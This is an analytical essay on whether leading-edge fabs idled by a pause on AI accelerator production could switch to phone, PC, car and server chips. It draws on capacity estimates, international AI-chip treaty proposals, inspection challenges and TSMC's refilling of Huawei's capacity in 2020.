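# Redirecting leading-edge chip capacity from AI accelerators to phones, cars and general-purpose servers

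## How advanced chips are made and how much of the capacity AI takes

AI accelerators are data-center chips designed mainly to train and run AI models. The largest families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Most of them start in the factories, or fabs, of TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry. A foundry makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC's most advanced fabs also make the main processors for iPhones and other expensive phones, many laptops and servers, and a few cars.

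If governments halted or capped accelerator production, those fabs would have spare capacity. They could leave it idle or use it to make processors for phones, personal computers, cars and general-purpose servers (civilian chips). No government has ordered such a switch, and it is unclear how well it would work. The same production lines would have to be able to make both kinds of chip, and there would have to be buyers for the extra civilian chips.

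Most of a fab's expense is in buildings and machines, so an idle fab costs nearly as much as a working one. If a foundry can make other chips during a pause on AI accelerators, it keeps its staff and income and has less reason to fight the pause or ask for compensation. The world's stock of AI chips still stops growing. The drawback is that a working fab can go back to making accelerators once the pause is over.

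That drawback is a form of compute overhang. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* found no agreed definition of the term and suggested that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* gives an older sense, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone develops the software. For a production pause, it is more useful to define the term broadly, as computing power, or the capacity to produce it, that builds up during the pause and that developers could use at once when the pause ends.

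According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an overhang from a cap on training leads to a burst of progress only if the cap ends suddenly (or developers evade it) and progress can then largely catch up with where it would have been without the cap. A cap that governments lift gradually is less of a worry.

People disagree about how much hardware would pile up during a pause on large training runs. The essay *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, and with it investment in making them. One reader replied that Nvidia would keep improving its products anyway. If it released three generations during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last, the reader calculated, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power at the end as at the start. Assuming a fourfold gain every year is generous, because the two generations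 the reader based it on came out two years apart.

Both sides were arguing about a pause in training, during which fabs might keep making accelerators and build up a stockpile. Halting accelerator production prevents that stockpile. Another reader in the same discussion preferred to aim a pause at chip factories, arguing that a five-year delay to a large factory is much harder to make up than lost time in software. Redirection loses part of that advantage because the factory keeps running. The overhang then consists of production lines instead of stored chips, and its size depends on how long a line needs to deliver finished accelerators again.

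### From wafer to finished chip

An accelerator starts as a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimeters across. The fab builds circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine prints a pattern from a plate called a mask, and other machines etch, coat and polish the surface. Each chip design needs a full set of masks that works only for that design.

Engineers call a generation of this process a node. TSMC calls its 5, 3 and 2 nanometer families N5, N3 and N2. The production lines for these families, and equivalent lines at makers such as Samsung and Intel, make up the world's leading-edge capacity. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a "4 nanometer" process from the N5 family, and their successor, Rubin, uses N3.

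The finished wafer holds many copies of the chip, each called a die. Accelerator dies are large, so a wafer yields only dozens of good ones. The research group Epoch AI assumes that 50% to 85% of dies at advanced nodes typically pass their tests, and that larger dies pass less often. It estimates that testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks.

The logic die does the computing, but it needs fast memory beside it. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips and comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC mounts logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections for a modern AI chip.

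The memory has to be on hand before CoWoS packaging begins. A failure at this stage is expensive because it means scrapping the die and memory along with the package. Packaging, final assembly and final testing take about eight weeks. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about ten weeks to get from a finished logic wafer to a sold accelerator, not counting the wafer's time in the fab.

A phone processor follows the first part of the same route. TSMC offers N3E and N3P, two improved versions of N3, for both phones and high-performance computing. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, the analysts Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) list the chips that share the N3 family. The non-AI chips are Apple's recent iPhone and Mac processors, Qualcomm's and MediaTek's best phone chips, and some of Intel's PC processors. The AI chips are Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3.

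Phone chips and AI accelerators take different routes after the wafer leaves the fab. Phone dies are small, so one wafer yields hundreds of them. They go through their own tests and then into a package such as TSMC's InFO-PoP, which combines the processor with ordinary DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers. Phone processors don't need HBM or CoWoS packaging.

A halt to accelerator production would therefore idle most CoWoS lines, regardless of how foundries used the logic wafers. Memory makers, however, can make ordinary memory from the DRAM wafers they now use for HBM.

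### What a change of product involves

Redirecting a line means changing its product mix (how its output is divided among different chips), which fabs do routinely as orders come and go. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers with 305 process technologies, or about 42 products per technology. That count includes old nodes and small orders, though, so it is weak evidence of how smoothly a fab could replace half its output at once.

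To switch an N3P line from accelerators to phone processors, operators load a different mask set. The test floor needs the phone chip's test program and the fittings that make contact with its dies. Packaging moves to InFO lines or outside packaging firms, which need spare capacity. TSMC sells no chips under its own name, so it can't fill an N3 line with phone processors unless a customer such as Apple, Qualcomm or MediaTek orders and pays for them.

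The machines stay in place, and most of the process steps stay the same. Some steps can change because a node comes in several versions. Chiam and colleagues note that N3E has far fewer layers that need extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most expensive kind of printing, than the first version of N3. Switching between versions shifts work from some machines to others, so the line may not make exactly as many wafers as before. Refitting a line from one node to another is a bigger job, even though N5 and N3 share some equipment for the later process steps, according to Global Semi Research.

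All of this presumes that the civilian chip already exists. If it is in production, its masks, test program and package are ready, and the fab can start more wafers soon after the customer orders them. (A fab that has never made the chip may need its own copy of the masks and some trial runs.)

A new chip takes much longer. Engineers have to design it for the node and then release the finished design to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry makes the masks and runs prototypes, and volume production begins only after the customer has tested the prototypes.

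TSMC's annual report for 2025 shows roughly how long chips take to reach volume production after tape-out. For N3C, a cheaper version of N3, TSMC received a customer's design in 2025 and expected volume production in 2026. Car chips take longer because they must pass extra reliability tests. Customers have taped out designs on N5A, the automotive version of N5, since 2023, and some of these products reached volume production in 2025. TSMC gives only calendar years, so the exact intervals are uncertain, but the earliest N5A designs probably took about two years. These intervals exclude the design work before tape-out.

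In the first year or so of a pause, the freed wafers could go only to civilian chips already in production on the same node or close to it. Phones and laptops have plenty of such designs on TSMC's N3 node, but cars have very few because TSMC didn't finish qualifying the automotive version until 2025.

### AI's share in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 12% of the world's output of 3 to 5 nanometer logic, but over 90% of both CoWoS capacity and HBM.

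Neither TSMC nor the chip designers publish these shares, so Epoch AI estimates them by working out supply and demand separately. For supply, it divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, for instance, TSMC's N3 revenue was $8.01 billion, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity at these nodes, so the world total is about 445,000 wafers.

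On the demand side, Epoch AI starts from estimated sales of each accelerator. It adds chips that Nvidia and AMD hold in inventory and chips that export controls left unsold. Then it converts chips into wafers:

wafers used = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

The CoWoS total is based on industry reports of TSMC's capacity, which grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. The HBM total is based largely on the memory maker Micron's figure of $35 billion for the whole HBM market in 2025. Because almost every input is uncertain, Epoch AI runs the calculation thousands of times with different plausible prices, yields and delays, and reports the median with a range around it.

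Epoch AI put AI's share of logic capacity at about 11% in the explorer it launched in May 2026 and at about 10% in its fuller methodology, which also gives shares of 87% for CoWoS and 90% for HBM.

AI used a similar number of wafers in both versions. Twelve percent of the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers in the first version is 380,000 to 420,000, and 10% of the 3.8 million in the fuller one is about 380,000. The total changed more than AI's consumption because the first version assumed a gap of about 16 weeks between making a logic die and shipping the accelerator. It therefore compared 2025's chips with wafers from September 2024 to August 2025, when output was lower. Under either version, a halt in 2025 would have freed roughly 32,000 to 35,000 leading-edge wafers a month. The buyers of the other 90% would have had to order about 11% more to use them all.

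AI accelerators used so little logic capacity because shortages of other components limited their output. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% or 99% of all CoWoS packaging capacity around the start of 2025. The packaging shortage then eased and HBM ran short, with the four taking 97% of supply by the last quarter. Logic lines were busy too, but an AI firm that wanted more wafers could outbid a phone maker for them.

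Redirection looks less favorable when measured by revenue than by wafer count. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $52.1 billion on chip components in 2025, including $7.0 billion on logic, $8.3 billion on CoWoS and $31.5 billion on HBM. If civilian buyers had taken every freed wafer at the same price, they would have replaced the $7.0 billion for logic but not the $8.3 billion for CoWoS, and TSMC would still have lost more than half of its income from these accelerators.

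### AI's share in 2026 and 2027

AI's share of N3 alone is very different. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues, using models from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Phones and PCs had been the main users of N3, but in 2026 all the main accelerator families were moving to it at once, and TSMC gave AI customers priority. The analysts expected the N3 lines to run at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026.

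A rise from 12% to 60% in one year would be astonishing, but the two sources measure different things.

| | Epoch AI | Chiam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025, in retrospect | 2026 and 2027, as a forecast |
| Nodes | N5 and N3 together | N3 alone |
| Chips counted as AI | Accelerators from four designers | Accelerators, host CPUs and networking chips |
| AI's share of wafers | 10% to 12% | Just under 60%, then 86% |

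Much of the gap arises because the figures cover different nodes. In 2025 N3 made up about 37% of the wafers that Epoch AI counted, and Apple probably used more of them than the four AI designers combined. AI's share of N3 could therefore rise steeply while its share of all the counted wafers rose much less.

黃 (2026) reports in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* that N3 brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and N5 another 28%, so N3 earned slightly more than half of the two nodes' combined revenue. By this rough measure, if AI took just under 60% of N3, that alone comes to about 30% of both nodes together.

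The true share must be higher, because Blackwell still used N5 and Chiam and colleagues expected it to outship Rubin in 2026. The calculation is rough because it mixes revenue with wafers and one quarter with a whole year. Still, it suggests that AI's share of the capacity Epoch AI measured has roughly tripled or more since 2025. Neither source's share includes N2, which made up another 8% of wafer revenue that quarter.

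Some of that increase comes from counting more kinds of chip. Chiam and colleagues include host CPUs, the general processors that send work to accelerators, and the networking chips that link accelerators together. Epoch AI leaves both out. A ban that covered only accelerators would at first free less than 60% of N3 capacity. Demand for the other chips would probably fall soon afterward, though, since many of them go into the same racks as accelerators.

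Epoch AI's figure errs in the other direction because it does not track AI chips from Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei and several others. Those chips fall into a remainder called "Other", along with phone chips, idle capacity and estimation error, so the remaining 88% to 90% does not measure civilian demand.

The wafer counts are more reliable. Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's N3 output in 2025 are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter, which is a small difference compared with the gap between 12% and 60%. The difference most likely comes from the price per wafer, because Epoch AI uses one N3 price for all customers and quarters. Die sizes and yields are also estimates, and errors in them directly affect the estimate of AI's share.

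The 86% forecast for 2027 deserves the most caution because it dates from March 2026 and TSMC has since changed its plans. In October the company brought volume production at its second Arizona fab forward to the third quarter of 2027 and announced another N3 fab in Taiwan for the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. The Arizona fab could add some wafers late in 2027. The Taiwan fab comes too late for that year but would add to the capacity that a longer pause could redirect.

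If the 86% figure is right, civilian customers would be left with 14% of N3 capacity, and they would have to buy about seven times as many N3 wafers to keep the lines full after a halt. Their share is low partly because phone makers were already planning to move to N2. A fab cannot make N2 designs on an N3 line, so lines emptied by a pause in 2027 could make older phone and PC chips immediately, but newer chips would need new N3 designs first.

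## What proposals to halt AI chip production would do with the fabs

People who propose limits on AI chips have written far more about tracking the chips than about what the fabs would make instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, goes into the most detail. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The coalition would gather AI chips into monitored data centers, where people could keep running today's AI systems. Fabs would go on making accelerators for those data centers.

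### Production under the MIRI draft

Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body would track every new AI chip from the fab through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data center. It would also monitor HBM production. Any plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they can monitor it, but it could keep making phone chips.

The coalition's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit is meant to prevent a breakout, in which a country leaves the agreement and races to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. It would still leave room to replace aging chips and modestly expand approved uses.

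Scher and colleagues don't suggest a specific limit on production. AI chips typically last only a few years, but the world's stock has grown so fast that most of it is still new. A limit close to replacement level would therefore leave a lot of fab capacity unused at first, and less as the stock aged and more chips needed replacing.

Under Article VI, if the owner decommissions or repurposes a monitored plant, the technical body oversees the change and, if satisfied, ends the monitoring. That makes sense for a fab that has lost its tools, but much less for an N3 line that has switched to phone processors, because the operators could switch back by loading other masks. Another paragraph of the article extends monitoring to plants "potentially producing AI chips". That describes every leading-edge line, so a redirected fab should arguably stay under inspection. The agreement would need to specify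 which paragraph prevails.

Scher and colleagues mention redirection most directly when they discuss a fallback. Governments could ban all new AI chips if inspectors could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. Someone would still have to check that the fabs were making only non-AI chips or had been decommissioned. Scher and colleagues prefer monitored production because a ban would sacrifice the benefits of new chips. Article VI of their draft agreement doesn't specify who would order the non-AI chips or who would pay for fabs without customers.

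Smuggling is common enough to make the fallback relevant. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 accelerator.) The MIRI draft allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, so 660,000 would be enough for about 41,000 clusters of the maximum size.

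Inspectors weren't following each of those chips from the fab, however, so fewer would probably be smuggled under the draft. Barnett (2026), who also co-wrote the draft, considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold, because so few factories are involved (*The Closing Window*).

The draft would make it somewhat harder to sell the output of redirected fabs. It classifies every chip made on a 28-nanometer or newer process as advanced, including those made on N5 and N3 lines. Members could trade non-AI advanced chips freely with one another but would need authorization to sell them to other countries. Unless nearly every country joined, a foundry looking for extra phone-chip customers would lose part of its market.

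Article VIII restricts research that advances the fabrication of AI-relevant chips. TSMC develops the same process families for phone and AI chips, so phone makers might have to stay on existing nodes if regulators applied the article strictly.

### Quotas, continued production or no fabs at all

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing power. Its legal tools include production quotas, export controls and licensing. Governments would set the quotas in advance, and auditors would later check the supply chain for violations. Unless governments added a rule, the foundry and its customers would decide how to use the production capacity left over under a quota on AI chips.

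*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only two, the MIRI draft and the pause button, include production caps. Three of the others include fab inspections. None of its categories covers what a fab would do with capacity that a cap left unused.

Koopmanschap and Barten believe that governments could halt AI chip production if they had to, because the world has only a handful of advanced fabs, packaging plants and HBM makers. They assess only technical feasibility, not commercial or legal obstacles. Redirecting capacity to other chips would mostly help with the commercial obstacles.

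Plan A, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in July 2026, depends on fabs continuing to make accelerators. *AI 2040*, the group's announcement, describes the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to let AI advance up to a shared ceiling, which they raise together.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains its chip controls in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments tell the fabs to ship only to licensed customers and send auditors to check that new chips reach data centers both sides can inspect. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development at systems about as capable as the best human experts, but those systems keep working. Alexander doesn't describe redirecting the fabs, and there would be little need to while accelerators had approved buyers.

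The Plan A pause lasts five years, and continued chip production could undermine it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a rival six months behind it, with the world's computing power doubling every six months. If the rival broke the agreement at the start of a pause, it would take 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it broke the agreement two years later, it would take only 5.7 months, because it would have more chips.

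The other side then has less time to respond, so both countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, which uses illustrative numbers, the agreement stops being worth that cost after about 19 months. A production cap that kept the stock of AI chips constant would stop the response time in the model from shrinking, which is a good argument for annual limits.

Some advocates of a halt would dismantle the compute supply chain rather than keep the fabs for other uses. They would shut down the leading-edge fabs and compensate the owners, and some would also destroy the lithography machines and disperse the engineering teams. They argue that consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years.

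AI accelerators used only about a tenth of leading-edge logic output in 2025, so closing the leading-edge fabs then would have mostly cut off supply to other customers. New phones and PCs would have had to go back to older nodes.

Dismantling the fabs would give the world more warning of an attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues discuss a milder version, in which governments stop chip production and perhaps destroy existing chips. A country that wanted to build superintelligence would then have to develop its own chip industry, which would be slow and conspicuous. Scher and colleagues doubt that the extra warning justifies the cost. Redirection costs less than dismantling but gives up most of the extra warning, because the fabs still work.

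### Telling an accelerator from a phone chip

If governments banned AI accelerators and let fabs make other chips, inspectors would have to tell the two apart. Scher and colleagues expect this to be easy for current designs, because AI chips have a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and specialized units for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in AI.

The proposals also acknowledge that a chip's appearance reveals little about its function. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors waited outside former missile plants and could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Chip inspectors would learn very little from a truck full of processors, so they would have to work inside the plant.

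Inspectors could start with the masks. If they knew which masks the operators loaded, and for how many wafers, they could work out how much of each design the fab was making. Die size is easy to check on the wafer, because accelerator dies are much larger. Finding matrix units takes more effort, because inspectors would need either the design files, which chip companies guard closely, or sample dies to examine under a microscope.

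Inspectors could separately check the declared number of accelerators against deliveries of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the output of CoWoS packaging lines, since phone processors use neither HBM nor CoWoS.

These checks would not be enough on their own, because a fab could make accelerator dies and store them unpackaged. A country with such a stockpile could skip the months that wafers spend in the fab and, by Epoch AI's estimate, finish accelerators in about ten weeks. Monitoring would have to begin at the fab, as it does in the MIRI draft.

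The legal definition is harder to get right. Article II of the draft defines AI chips as those designed mainly for AI computation, including GPUs, TPUs and neural processing units (NPUs). Nearly every new phone processor contains an NPU. The definition may also include other hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI.

Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. They therefore propose measuring a cluster's total computing power and memory. A cluster would need monitoring if its chips could train or run AI and together exceeded 16 H100-equivalents.

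That rule works in a data center, where inspectors can count the chips. But a fab's operator must know whether each design is allowed before starting any wafers, and the draft leaves the details to an annex. Governments could set a performance limit per chip, but designers would build chips that fall just under it, as Nvidia did with its H20 for the Chinese market.

#### Gaming GPUs

High-end gaming GPUs have matrix units, and Nvidia's latest generation is made on the same N5 process family as its Blackwell accelerators. The largest model, the RTX 5090, has a die of about 750 square millimeters, compared with 814 for an H100. But the card uses ordinary graphics memory and conventional packaging, so inspectors who monitored only HBM and CoWoS would miss it.

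*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a well-funded buyer could build a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or millions of consumer GPUs over ten years. Better enforcement could cut that number to about a third. High-end consumer GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar.

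The MIRI draft would cover a large collection of gaming GPUs. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents includes 1,280 GB of memory, the total in 40 RTX 5090s with 32 GB each. Such a collection would be hard to find because shops sell the cards one at a time. A foundry that filled its freed N5 wafers with gaming GPUs would also keep adding to the world's AI hardware, so a halt would probably have to include the largest gaming GPUs, even though they are consumer products.

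#### Server CPUs

A server CPU can run a website or send work to accelerators, and an inspector at the fab can't tell which it will do. To separate the two uses, governments would have to track sales.

Restricting CPUs as well may not be worth the trouble, because they do far less matrix arithmetic than accelerators, and few new AI racks would need host CPUs if nobody were making accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude both CPUs and consumer GPUs from their analysis and leave open whether either could be used to break an agreement.

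#### Accelerators without HBM

Some AI chips don't use HBM. Groq's chips keep AI models in fast memory on the die, and in 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, an accelerator with the kind of memory used in gaming cards. If the law defined accelerators by their use of HBM, such chips would be legal and more companies would design them.

Chips with large matrix units but limited memory bandwidth are poorly suited to training the largest models, which involves moving huge amounts of data in and out of memory. They can still run existing models, and Barnett warns that an AI system able to automate AI research could make rapid progress on them without large training runs. The design files would reveal these chips, because matrix units take up much of the die.

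A list of approved designs might be easier to enforce than a definition of forbidden ones. Fabs would be allowed to make only chips that inspectors had examined, so the rules would not have to define every future accelerator. The MIRI draft already has a list like this for AI training methods. Phone makers would dislike having to submit secret designs months before launch, and a slow review could delay the civilian chips that redirection depends on.

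### Training AI on consumer devices

Redirection would put more computing power into phones and PCs, and in principle someone could link those devices to train AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take about 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. He can barely imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many devices, and he thinks it couldn't do so secretly.

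Linking small chips is also inefficient because each has little memory and they exchange data slowly. The largest decentralized training run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used AI chips.

The risk rises as people buy more hardware. According to Alexander, Plan A would have governments act if consumer hardware production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. They could introduce cap-and-trade, in which manufacturers buy and sell a limited number of production permits, or require companies to redesign consumer chips so that nobody can train AI on them. They could also combine the two by capping ordinary chips and allowing unlimited production of redesigned ones.

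Alexander expects production to double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates. It could double sooner in Plan A's scenario, where AI makes the economy grow by more than 100% in some years.

Redirection alone probably wouldn't double production. Leading-edge lines supply only the more expensive devices, and in 2025 the freed wafers would have added only 11% to the lines' other output. A halt in 2027 would free many more wafers. The newest chips are also the fastest, so total computing power would rise more than the number of devices. If production approached the threshold, governments would have to cap the chips they were relying on to keep the fabs busy.

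Redesigned chips would avoid that conflict but would take a year or more to arrive. Until then, the extra wafers would go into phone and PC chips without the new restrictions.

It is also unclear how to make a phone chip that can't train AI. Phones use matrix units to process photos and speech, and training relies on the same arithmetic. Slowing the connections between chips would probably affect phone users less than removing these units would. Scher and colleagues list a similar limit among their options for data center chips.

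The estimate of 5% to 10% will also go out of date quickly. Barnett cites studies in which the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the slowest of these rates, matching today's frontier models two years from now would take only about 0.6% to 1.1% of today's devices. Barnett writes that limits on computing power would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Restrictions on AI research could slow this trend, but Barnett expects them to be hard to enforce.

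Alexander's point about secrecy applies best to devices that people already own. A government could instead buy new chips before they reached consumers and connect them in one building, where data moves much faster than over home internet connections. Gaming GPUs would suit this far better than phone processors. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters as one defense against training spread over many small sites, but inspectors would still have to find the clusters.

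Some critics of Plan A worry about personal freedom and ask whether people would need a license to buy a laptop. Alexander replies that buyers would at most pay a tax, and only until manufacturers had redesigned their chips. But even a temporary tax would hinder redirection, because it would discourage people from buying phones and PCs just when foundries needed to sell more chips for them.

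## Huawei's removal from TSMC in 2020

In 2020 the US government gave TSMC four months' notice to stop supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers. Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, designed chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon and had TSMC make them. TSMC found other buyers for the capacity almost at once, but demand for advanced chips was unusually strong that year.

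### The rule and the last shipments

A US ban cut Huawei off from American suppliers in 2019. In May 2020 the Trump administration extended it to foreign chipmakers that use US-made production equipment, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020). From May 15, these chipmakers needed a US license for any new order from Huawei or HiSilicon. They had until September 14 to ship existing orders.

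TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders immediately. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang said on TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) in July that the company had started no wafers for Huawei since May 15 and planned to ship it none after September 14. Chief executive C.C. Wei confirmed on the *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) that TSMC would ship nothing to Huawei in the fourth quarter.

TSMC therefore had room for other customers' wafers from mid-May, while it was still finishing and selling Huawei's last wafers. It had about four months to fill the empty slots before its sales would fall.

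Huawei probably built up a stock of chips before the rule took effect. AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments in September* mentions widespread speculation that Huawei had placed very large orders because it expected a ban. When an analyst asked about this in July, Huang declined to discuss a specific customer.

TSMC's sales figures are consistent with early stockpiling. In the second quarter of 2020, its revenue from Chinese customers was about 65% higher than a year earlier, while its total revenue was up 34%. Some of the increase may have come from growth in Huawei's business. Between the second and third quarters, revenue from China rose only slightly faster than the total, which makes sense if TSMC was just finishing wafers it had started by May 15.

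### How much TSMC depended on HiSilicon

TSMC didn't publish HiSilicon's share of its revenue in these quarterly results, but the drop in sales to China gives a rough estimate. TSMC assigns revenue to regions mainly by where its customers are headquartered, so sales to HiSilicon counted as sales to China.

Chinese customers provided 22% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2020, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2020), and 6% in the fourth, according to Zhu (2021). Their spending fell from about $2.7 billion to $0.8 billion. If TSMC's other Chinese customers spent the same amount in both quarters, HiSilicon had been spending about $1.9 billion a quarter, or 16% of TSMC's revenue. The same method gives about 14% to 15% for the first two quarters of the year. These estimates are too low if the other Chinese customers spent more after Huawei left, and too high if they spent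 less.

Huawei probably spent much of this money on wafers from TSMC's two newest nodes at the time, N7 and N5. Analysts on the July call treated Huawei as an important N5 customer, and N7's share of TSMC's revenue fell when Huawei left. If HiSilicon had bought only N7 and N5 wafers, it would have accounted for more than a third of TSMC's revenue from those nodes in the third quarter. It probably bought wafers from older nodes too, so its actual share was probably lower.

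### How TSMC refilled the capacity

In July an analyst asked whether TSMC could quickly refill its most advanced lines. Wei said it would be "no problem", even for N5, but wouldn't explain how TSMC would find the orders, saying that was company strategy. Huang said some short-term impact was inevitable.

TSMC had just raised its forecast for 2020 revenue growth from the mid-to-high teens to more than 20%. Huang cited the new forecast as a sign that refilling the capacity Huawei had used was going fairly well. In October the company raised the forecast again, to about 30%, and revenue actually grew 31.4%.

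The table shows the last three quarters with Huawei shipments and the first quarter without them. Figures for the first half of the year come from TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2020) for the second quarter. Fourth-quarter revenue comes from TSMC (2021), and the fourth-quarter wafer count is the 12.4 million wafers TSMC shipped in the whole year minus those it shipped in the first three quarters.

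| Quarter of 2020 | Revenue | Wafers shipped | N7 share of wafer revenue | N5 share of wafer revenue | Revenue from China | Revenue from North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10.31 billion | 2.93 million | 35% | 0% | 22% | 56% |
| Second | $10.38 billion | 2.99 million | 36% | 0% | 21% | 58% |
| Third | $12.14 billion | 3.24 million | 35% | 8% | 22% | 59% |
| Fourth | $12.68 billion | About 3.25 million | 29% | 20% | 6% | 73% |

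TSMC shipped about as many wafers in the fourth quarter as in the third, so other customers replaced Huawei's wafers roughly one for one, though not necessarily on the same nodes. Revenue rose because more of the wafers were N5, which sold for more.

TSMC's monthly revenue dipped only slightly after it stopped shipping to Huawei. TSMC (2020) reported revenue of NT$127.6 billion for September, the last month of those shipments. Revenue was 8% lower in December, the weakest month that followed, at NT$117.4 billion, and recovered to NT$126.8 billion in January (TSMC, 2021).

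#### Utilization

TSMC described its utilization (the share of capacity in use) without giving a percentage. In October Huang called it very high across almost all nodes. In January, on the *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), he said it had been "extremely high" in the first quarter without Huawei.

TSMC's profits suggest that other buyers took up Huawei's capacity. Huang said that a one-percentage-point change in utilization moves TSMC's gross margin by 0.4 points. If losing Huawei had idled a tenth of the company's capacity, the margin would have dropped by about four points. Instead it rose from 53.4% to 54%, even though TSMC was still absorbing the startup costs of N5. TSMC therefore probably did not have to offer large discounts to attract other buyers.

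There may have been a short gap at N7. Its revenue fell by roughly a sixth in the fourth quarter of 2020. In the first quarter of 2021, N7 was back at 35% of TSMC's total revenue, which had barely changed at NT$362.4 billion (TSMC, 2021), so N7 revenue had recovered completely.

The N7 lines may have been busy even while N7 revenue dipped, because a foundry records revenue when it ships wafers, months after starting them. Huang said TSMC would ship some of its fourth-quarter output in the following quarter. Some phone makers were also moving from N7 to N5 at the time, which would have lowered N7 revenue even if Huawei had stayed.

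#### The replacement customers

TSMC did not say who took Huawei's place. Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek are the obvious candidates, and the regional figures suggest it was mainly the three American companies. In the fourth quarter, North American customers spent about NT$77 billion more than a year earlier, while Chinese customers spent about NT$48 billion less. The usual autumn rise in phone orders is unlikely to explain the shift, because the figures compare the same quarter in both years.

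Apple probably took the largest part of Huawei's former capacity. TSMC's phone revenue rose 13% in the fourth quarter despite the loss of a major phone maker, and N5 revenue more than doubled. An analyst on the January call described Apple as the usual key user of TSMC's newest nodes. Qualcomm may also have contributed, but TSMC's figures don't separate the two.

AMD may well have taken some of Huawei's former N7 wafers, though probably not until early 2021. It was making its PC and server processors on N7, and TSMC counts such chips as high-performance computing. TSMC's revenue from that category fell 14% in the fourth quarter of 2020, but the company credited it with supporting its business in early 2021, just as N7 recovered.

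MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, falls under Asia Pacific in TSMC's accounts. TSMC's combined revenue from all regions other than China and North America rose by less than $0.4 billion between the third and fourth quarters, so MediaTek's direct share of the replacement orders was probably small.

### Why refilling was fast

The replacement chips must have been almost entirely existing designs. Only about seven months passed between the May rule and the end of the first quarter without Huawei, and a new chip usually needs longer than that to go from tape-out to volume production. Customers that had already taped out chips for N7 or N5 could order more wafers.

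There were plenty of such designs. On the October call, an analyst said the number of N7 tape-outs was probably a record. Wei reported strong tape-out activity at N5 for both phones and high-performance computing.

Customers also had good reason to order more, because people working and studying at home were buying PCs and phone makers were preparing new 5G models. Wei estimated that a 5G phone contained 30% to 40% more silicon than a 4G phone. The extra silicon helped TSMC grow even though it expected the number of phones sold worldwide to fall by more than 10% in 2020.

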